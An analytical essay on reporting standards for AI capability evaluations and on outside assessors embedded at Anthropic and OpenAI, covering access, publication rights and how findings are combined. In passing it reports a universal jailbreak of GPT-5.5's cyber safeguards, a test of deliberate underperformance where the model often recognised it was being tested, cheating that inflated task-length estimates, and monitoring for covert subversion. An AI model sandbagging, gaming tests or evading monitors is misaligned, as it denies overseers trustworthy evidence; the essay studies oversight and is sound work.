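In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests because many developers' reports lacked basic details. They mention developers who claimed that a model scored above the human average but didn't explain how expert the humans were. Some developers gave scores only for models that still had their safeguards, so a reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant the model lacked the ability or had refused to answer. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about the change when they compare o3's score with older ones.

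*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) reviewed published evaluations and found that most reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *Position* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from published evaluations, which are people's test scores used for comparison with a model's. It concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between models and people.

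A review of documents can't show whether a team skipped a check or ran it without recording it. These reviews also covered AI evaluation in general. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 discloses the earlier snapshot and the chemist who gave the model a score of 0, so the 2025 findings don't describe every current system card.

A team that relies on outside test scores may learn less than it expects from the name of the test. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for one Llama model on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. After a long investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses, the software that gives a model the questions and marks its answers.

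### The 28 criteria of STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues drafted STREAM from an earlier checklist and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories. Suppose a report contains only this line: "The model scored 54% on a virology test, below expert level."

| Category (number of criteria) | What the report must give | What a reader of the line can't tell |
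|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Who might misuse the ability and how, which scores would show that it is present or absent, a sample question | Whether 54% is reassuring |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, how graders worked and how far they agreed | Whether there were 20 questions or 500 |
| Model elicitation (3) | Exact version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Whether the model refused some questions |
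| Model performance (3) | Typical scores, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Whether another run might have scored 65% |
| Baseline performance (5) | Who the human comparison group were, how they worked and what they scored, or another comparison | Who the "experts" were |
| Results interpretation (5) | Conclusions and what would disprove them, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation, disagreements | Whether anyone objected |

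Six of the criteria apply only to tests with human or automated graders, which a multiple-choice test doesn't need, and two apply only to tests without a human comparison group. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison group therefore has 20 criteria to meet.

A report gets one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting the stated minimum and nothing otherwise. For half a point on the model version criterion, the developer must say which version it tested, whether it released that version and which safeguards were on. For the full point, a developer that tested only some other version must also estimate how much the two differ in ability. This matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages ability. Anthropic suspected something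 similar of the snapshot its experts used.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a test's designers published human scores in their own paper and the developer leaves them out of its report, the developer gets no credit for them. The rule is strict, but it suits teams that rely on the report, because they shouldn't have to search other documents to interpret one number.

### One line, rewritten

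Here is the same invented result with the main items filled in:

> We tested whether the model could help people with an undergraduate science degree fix failed virology experiments, which is help they would probably need to make a known pathogen. The test does not measure practical skill at the bench. Two university virologists wrote the multiple-choice questions. Two others answered them before seeing the key, and we removed six disputed questions, which left 120. We print a typical question below, without the name of the virus. We tested an earlier snapshot with its refusals removed. The released model scores about two points higher on a general biology test. The snapshot could search the web, and we chose the best of four prompts on a separate set of questions. Over five runs it averaged 54%, plus or minus 9 points. Without the web it averaged 49%. Twelve virologists from three universities,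 whom we paid for three hours each and who could also search the web, averaged 62%. Before testing, we decided that a score below 40%, the average for science students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. It scored higher, so this test does not rule the ability out. We judge the model to be below the threshold because of the expert trials in the next section, and we would reverse that judgement if most of those experts rated the model as equal to a specialist. One of our two reviewers thinks it already is. We expect the next model to score 60% to 65% on this test. We had six working days to interpret the results before release.

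The original line was true, but a manager would probably have taken it as a negative finding, although the developer had decided that only a score below 40% would count as one. The relying team needed no knowledge of virology to find this out, because it only had to compare two numbers, one of which was missing.

The margin of error shows why the number of questions matters. If the model answers a share s of n questions correctly, and the questions are a fair sample of those the designers might have asked, the margin is roughly

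1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n).

With s = 0.54 and n = 120, the margin is about 9 points. With 30 questions, it would be about 18. If the model tends to give the same answers each time, running the same questions many more times wouldn't reduce the margin much, so a margin based only on repeated runs can be far too narrow. In the example, the virologists' average lies just inside the model's margin, so "below expert level" is less certain than it sounded, although a question-by-question comparison might resolve the uncertainty.

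### A full account of a weak test

Developers can comply with STREAM and still rely on bad tests, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, and they warn readers not to use it directly to judge whether a model is safe. A team that never compared its automated grader with people can get full credit for that criterion by briefly explaining why not. Describing how experts reviewed an answer key also earns full credit, even if the key is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam had expert review and two audits before release, but its organisers estimate that experts dispute about 15% of the answers.

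Adding up the points would make matters worse. Suppose a report meets 18 of the 20 criteria for a multiple-choice test but doesn't state what score would rule out the ability or how the ability was elicited. The report scores 90%, but a team relying on it can't tell whether a low result is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Readers can allow for a weakness they can see, but only if they recognise it as a weakness. In the earlier worked example, poor elicitation nearly tripled the risk remaining after a negative finding, and the summary line did not mention the poor elicitation. But a security engineer who learns that the biology team tried four prompts may not know whether four is a lot.

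A relying team can deal with this by making a few of the reporting items conditions for relying on a result. It might accept a result as a negative finding only if, before the test, the originating team set a score below which the ability would be ruled out, and the model then scored below it. It might also require a test of the released version, or of one at least as capable, and an independent check of the answer key. The rewritten result would fail the first condition. Specialists would have to help set these conditions, but people from other teams could apply most of them.

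Developers may also fill in a form without conveying much. To make this harder, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone independent had reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two reports with a near-final version of the standard, then clarified its wording. The trial was small, and neither change would stop a company from lying. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

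### What the government institutes standardised

A shared protocol goes further than a reporting standard because several teams agree on the test procedure before they run it. In July 2026 the network of government institutes that ran the joint exercises completed its first guidance of this kind, written for third-party evaluators. The network hopes to make these evaluators' results easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

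The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* distinguishes between getting answers from a model and marking them. Marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should hold them constant to find out whether a prompt suits one model better than another, but may need a different prompt for each model if they want to know the most it can do.

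Adjusting prompts for each model answers a common objection to uniform tests, that a prompt written for one company's model can make another company's look weak. But a team that keeps adjusting its prompts may fit them to the test questions and overestimate the model. The network's remedy is to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the result, so that teams relying on the result can see whether a score of 70% came from the second attempt or the fortieth.

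Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare automated marking with human judgement on a representative sample, inspect test questions by hand where they can, and consider whether a program can mark the ability without distorting it. A team that tests only what a program can score may measure something easier than the dangerous capability it intended to measure.

The main limitation of the network's guidance is that it covers only existing automated tests, and not how to interpret their results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and models' behavioural tendencies, assessments that need subject experts, and studies of how much a model helps people. For Mythos 5.1, the guidance would cover the multiple-choice virology test, but not the expert assessments Anthropic relied on for its CB-2 judgement or most of the misalignment team's work. UK AISI reports that the network will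 turn to agents next.

UK AISI reports that participants at an earlier meeting thought templates for third-party reports could be useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be. A flexible template can fit both a hacking exercise and a virology quiz, but evaluators can leave out awkward facts more easily than with a rigid one, where a missing item is easy to spot.

### When everyone uses the same protocol

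A fault in a shared protocol affects everyone who uses it. Suppose ten teams each design their own test, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault. On average one team gets a wrong result, and the chance of at least one wrong result is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × … (10 times) ≈ 65%.

Suppose the ten teams adopt one protocol instead, and joint review cuts the chance of a fault to 3%. The average number of wrong results falls from 1 to 0.3. But 3% of the time all ten teams are wrong and their results agree, whereas with separate designs a wrong result would usually differ from the others.

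The better choice depends on how the results will be used. A developer comparing ten models wants fewer errors and comparable scores, so it should probably use the common protocol. Someone about to release one dangerous model based on ten matching negative findings should worry much more about the 3%.

The network's own recommendation doesn't fully avoid this danger. It leaves elicitation flexible but calls for uniform marking, and varied prompts wouldn't expose a shared marking fault like the one in Singapore's maths test. Checking a sample by hand might, which is why the human comparison is so important when teams share a grader. One team could also mark the same answers with a program it wrote itself. The teams would keep their comparable scores and have at least one result that could reveal a fault in the shared grader.

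### Who produced a score and who agreed on the method

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common reporting layer for results that are scattered across company reports, papers and leaderboards. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation, wants the fields for each result to include the prompts, the settings, who ran the test and the material needed to repeat it. It treats each published result as a claim and each empty field as "a claim not made".

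Knowing who ran each test helps a relying team avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, a model may have four published scores on a biology test, three of which repeat the developer's number. A team that knows where each score came from can see that there are only two results. It still can't assume that a third party's score is independent, since the third party may have used the developer's prompts and harness. A developer that publishes everything needed to repeat its test may also be easier to check than an outsider that publishes only a number.

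STREAM gives no credit for a missing item, while the coalition records the gap without calling it an error. The coalition's approach is fairer to a small research group that never meant to support a release decision. A release manager should be stricter, because she still lacks the missing fact even if the team had an innocent reason for leaving it out.

*Evaluation Cards* also includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, with two reviewers working on each step. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that the review may favour highly cited work and relied on subjective judgement. The review also fed into a Delphi study, which a project called Evals-Consensus.AI ran to find out which practices evaluators agree on. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer a survey separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

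The project has launched its first guidance, along with a public statement signed by people and organisations around the world, according to the monthly newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026). The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. ALTER (2026), an Israeli policy organisation that lent a staff member to the project, wrote in its mid-year update that the survey was complete but the results paper was still being written. So the recommendations came out before the paper that should show how the experts reached them.

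The missing details matter because "experts agreed" can hide a split between groups. Suppose 100 people take part: 60 academics, 20 laboratory staff, 10 auditors and 10 regulators. If 80% support counts as consensus, a proposal that developers need not share test logs could pass with the votes of every academic and laboratory employee, even if all the auditors and regulators, who most need to rely on other people's tests, opposed it. A useful results paper would give the number of participants from each group, the rule for consensus and each group's votes. ALTER expects the paper to make disagreement as well as agreement easier to see, and does not present it as a final answer.

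Lawmakers have already written rules that assume more agreement about testing than exists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) asks what that state of the art is, and suggests that seeking consensus may reveal gaps such as the lack of an agreed biosecurity test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object that policymakers invoke evaluations as if they were standards. They point out that standards normally come from deliberation among experts, whereas companies that sell AI help to design and promote these evaluations. Their objection is a good reason to ask who wrote a protocol, but it doesn't show that company-written tests are worse. Banning company involvement would also exclude many of the people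 who know how to elicit a model's full capabilities.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Some details that would help a team relying on a report would also help an attacker. A full virology question with its best answer, for example, could serve as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact such details, as long as the sample question still shows how hard the task is. A developer can also withhold information and still get credit for an item if it shows the information to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

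Most items in the rewritten result need no such treatment, because the number of questions, the snapshot, the margin of error and the dissenting reviewer reveal nothing about how to grow a virus. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should share enough for others to understand, trust and use their results. In UK AISI's summary, the institute wants evaluators to be open about purpose and method but to withhold dangerous data sets and jailbreaks. A developer that cites biosecurity to justify omitting its number of test runs is probably hiding something else or hasn't thought about it.

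The independent body's statement should name what the reviewers saw, what they checked and what they concluded. "We have reviewed the test" could mean that a biologist worked through 30 questions or that an official read a summary. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would know what the review covered.

Experts can also discuss methods in confidence. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up an invitation-only group on biological evaluations, which is to produce voluntary guidance and reporting conventions. Members compare published methods without operational details, and nobody may attribute a remark to a person or organisation. Those rules make people more likely to admit problems with their own tests. But NTI doesn't publish the membership list, so outsiders who read the conventions won't know which developers or test suppliers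 contributed to them. *Audit Cards* criticised this kind of omission in evaluation reports.

Technology may let evaluators test a model while both the questions and the model stay secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, although it still had to trust Google for parts of the process. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The method protects the questions, but a team at another organisation that wants to rely on the result learns only that a test took place.

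The problem is smaller inside a developer, because the biology team can share more with the cyber team than with the public. It can show the cyber team an unredacted page in a locked room, or at least everything except the questions and answers. Biosecurity doesn't justify giving colleagues a one-page summary that contains less than the published system card.

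## Scope, access and publication rights of outside assessors

An assessor who works inside a developer can read evidence that the developer will never publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR had begun working there in this way, and it named two other evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Each organisation has its own field and contract. A reader of all their reports is in much the same position as the cyber team with its one-page summary, except that the signatures come from different organisations.

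### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This level of access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Publication | Example |
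|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly scoped investigation needs | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. The news site Infobae reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR had much less freedom when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

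Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. Most findings about risk probably don't depend on the architecture, but an assessor checking whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour might need to know how the model is built.

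SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR declined to review subjects outside its expertise, and SecureBio's review begins to fill that gap. As a first-tier reviewer, however, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio doesn't yet have that freedom, although it covers the field in which Anthropic's threshold judgement is among the hardest to check.

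Some biological details should not be published, but they could be redacted. Readers can see that a report has been redacted, but they may never learn that a blocked report existed. There is no public sign that Anthropic has blocked one. It let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

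Accenture's role is broader and less settled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. One client's fees may not matter much to a firm of Accenture's size, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology.

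### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI divided the work by question. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors' own descriptions and press reports.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge four claims about whether models subvert their developer's control | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
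| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor training and find faults | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; a handful of models |

Apollo's four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI, amount to this:

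1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, somebody could detect the reasoning.

The evidence for the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempted subversion inside the company, and that monitoring would have caught 90% of such cases without raising false alarms. If the records show no attempt, the chance that there was one falls to

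(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the monitors would have caught only half of such cases, it falls only to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

Apollo is assessing both claims, so it can make this adjustment itself. But some of the best evidence about the monitors may come from METR, which plans a second assessment of whether OpenAI's systems recognise dangerous behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), METR and OpenAI were still discussing that assessment's scope when they announced the agreement. Transluce's review could also change what Apollo should conclude about the second claim. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests rarely provoke bad behaviour even in models prone to it, a clean result on those tests is weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

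Goodfire differs from the other assessors. It will publish what it learns as the work goes on, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a team relying on its findings should be careful about counting Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion, because helping to improve a training run is different from judging it.

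### What an assessor may repeat

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. If Apollo finds logs that show the gap, it can report the gap as its own finding. If it has no access to those logs, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

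There is a reasonable case for this rule. An engineer may be wrong or know about only one of two monitors, and a public report that relied on one conversation could mislead everyone who cited it. Attestation also makes the company accountable for a specific statement. But a company can attest to something false in good faith, as Anthropic nearly did about training pressure in METR's first sabotage review.

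So a team relying on Apollo's reports needs to know how Apollo learned each fact. If Apollo found the logs itself, the team has evidence from an outsider. A fact that OpenAI attested to rests on OpenAI's word, and the team should not give it extra weight for appearing under Apollo's name. A refusal to attest is harder to interpret, since OpenAI might refuse because the statement was false, confidential or embarrassing. Apollo says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, which helps, but an outsider will seldom be able to tell which reason applied.

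Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. The non-profit says it will have access from early December to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. It can ask for more, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power and equipment. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part.

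Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive those results in the full, unredacted report. If a fault appears only in an internal model, Transluce's public report could be accurate about every model it covers and still mislead METR or Apollo about OpenAI's tests. Those two groups would presumably have to learn of the fault from OpenAI or the committee.

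In the spring, testers at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single method of getting past its cyber safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem, and that outside testers it had organised confirmed that the final configuration blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test that configuration, so it could not confirm the repair. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word. That slightly understates the outside testers' role, although it was OpenAI that described their results.

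### Reasons for the limits, and objections

Companies give two main reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access are meant to see more and publish reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. But a company's most valuable secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open.

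*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes OpenAI's principle that it should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal practice for software flaws, where early publication can help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding such as "the company's tests rarely detect deception", which is of little use to an attacker but which a release manager might need right away.

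Critics mostly compare OpenAI's terms with a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk to employees on an approved list, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators until the company fired him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back.

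OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Anthropic had also written in September that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, but a month later it gave METR far broader terms than OpenAI will give Apollo or Transluce. The lack of a standard explains why the terms vary, but not why OpenAI's are narrower.

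For a team that relies on the reports, the approved list of employees is probably a bigger problem than the redactions. An assessor knows when a company has removed a paragraph and can usually warn readers, but it may never learn what an employee outside the list would have told it. For example, an engineer who noticed that a monitor was off may be on a team that nobody thought to include.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves some of the assessors' staff and sets different terms for each organisation. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The article also points out that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had written that an assessor should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. In the first phase, METR can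 choose what to look for and how to test it, but only within one training run.

More access can give assessors more material than they can analyze themselves. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. Six people with an employee's access to a large developer will face the same problem on a larger scale, and anyone using their findings should ask which parts of the material a person read.

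Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad OpenAI is doing this at all, and with credible partners, but should also say clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. An assessor who has narrow access and is open about its limits can still produce a sound finding on a narrow question, as long as nobody later quotes it as an answer to a wider one.

### Assurance levels and reporting standards

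*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes labelling this difference with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. By AAL-4, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

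Transluce's six-week pilot would be near the bottom of this scale, and METR's standing team at Anthropic would presumably be higher. None of the new arrangements seems close to the top, because the assessors still rely on the developer to tell them which systems and records exist.

A label of this kind would help a cyber team that can't judge an assessor's methods but needs to know how hard the assessor looked. Each finding would need its own label, though, because a single label for the whole company would overrate some findings or underrate others. At Anthropic, an outside finding about misalignment might deserve a higher level than one about biology, because METR has more access than SecureBio.

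Industry practice is looser. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer. It describes three uses for them: confirming a developer's evaluation, adding an independent method and supplying expertise the developer lacks. These uses support different degrees of reliance. An assessor that only reruns the developer's test will repeat that test's faults, while one that supplies missing expertise may be the only party who understands the result, so no one at the developer can check it.

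The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If the other three did the same, readers could at least compare how freely each had worked.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation and the checks for problems such as cheating. It gives examples of why these details matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from cheating. In a cyber test by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by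 up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a score a lower bound. If the report doesn't, an assessor in another field could easily mistake the score for a ceiling.

### What the law requires

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties that the Code helps developers meet have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

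The outside review requirement in Illinois's SB 315 takes effect later, so it does not govern the programmes described here. OpenAI and Anthropic both link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which they and other companies agreed to independent review. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that its assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

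Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics think private arrangements can't work without state regulation, and that they compare the conflicts of interest with those in accounting. This objection applies less to METR than to a paid firm, since METR takes no money from AI companies. But Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to invite it back.

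### Who joins the findings

No published contract, standard or law seems to specify how one outside assessor of an AI developer should treat another's finding. Transluce's published terms cover access, pay, staff, disputes and redactions, but not what its team should do with a result from another assessor, such as Apollo. OpenAI's playbook lists what a report should contain but does not address using another assessor's report. The July guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results. Group auditors, by contrast, have a standard for using other auditors' findings.

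Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might block its release. Reassuringly, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Anyone with a negative finding about GPT-5.5's capabilities needed to know both results, but nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for passing them on and asking whether any capability finding should change.

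At present the developer combines the assessors' findings, since only it sees them all, and Anthropic has written that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. This is partly right, because somebody must make the release decision, but the assessors are supposed to check the developer's judgement. Anthropic compares its scheme with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator that can combine their findings and act on them, while METR's team has no such body to report to.

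There are at least three ways to fill the gap. To compare them, suppose SecureBio reports that a new model is below the biology threshold, and three weeks later METR finds that the model often recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

A lead assessor would write one joint opinion and take responsibility for it, as a group auditor does. At Anthropic the lead would probably be METR, which has the most access. METR could see without knowing virology that SecureBio's finding assumed the model was trying to do well, and could ask SecureBio to recheck the transcripts. Readers would also know that METR was responsible if nobody asked. But METR might give too much weight to the risks it understands best, and could garble a biological caveat when shortening SecureBio's report. It would therefore be sensible to let SecureBio approve the sentences that describe its finding, and add a dissent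 if the two disagree.

Under mutual review, each assessor would read the others' drafts and state which of its own conclusions they affect. SecureBio's biologists would read METR's finding themselves, and they know best which of their tests it undermines. No assessor would have authority over another. But no one would be responsible for the whole, so each might assume that another had followed up. The work would also grow quickly as assessors are added, because four form six pairs and ten form 45. If assessors read one another's drafts too early, they may start to agree for social reasons, which would reduce the value of having several.

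A separate panel that did no assessments itself could question both teams without an earlier conclusion to defend, and it would be the best of the three at settling a dispute between them. But a panel that saw only finished reports might notice the problem weeks after both teams had moved on, perhaps after the release. One that could re-examine the evidence would need nearly as much access and nearly as many rare specialists as METR. A panel's independence would also depend on who appointed it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report and could do some of this work, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is not an outside panel.

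Because so few qualified people are available, a lead assessor looks like the most practical option for routine releases. A panel makes more sense when assessors disagree about a model near a threshold. Nobody has tried either design with several embedded AI assessors, so this is a guess based on how each would probably fail.

All three would run into the secrecy rules. Anthropic's agreement with METR separates the six-person team from the rest of METR's staff, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If the team can't show its evidence to those colleagues, it presumably can't show it to SecureBio without new permission. The separation would also make it hard for METR's staff at OpenAI to warn of a fault that their colleagues had found at Anthropic, even if both companies used the same supplier.

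A clause in each contract could fix much of this by letting outside assessors working with the same developer read one another's unredacted findings, under the same duty of secrecy, and requiring each to record whether those findings changed its own. The developer would not have to disclose anything more to the public, and a biology assessor could learn that the model had recognised it was being tested without waiting for a published report.
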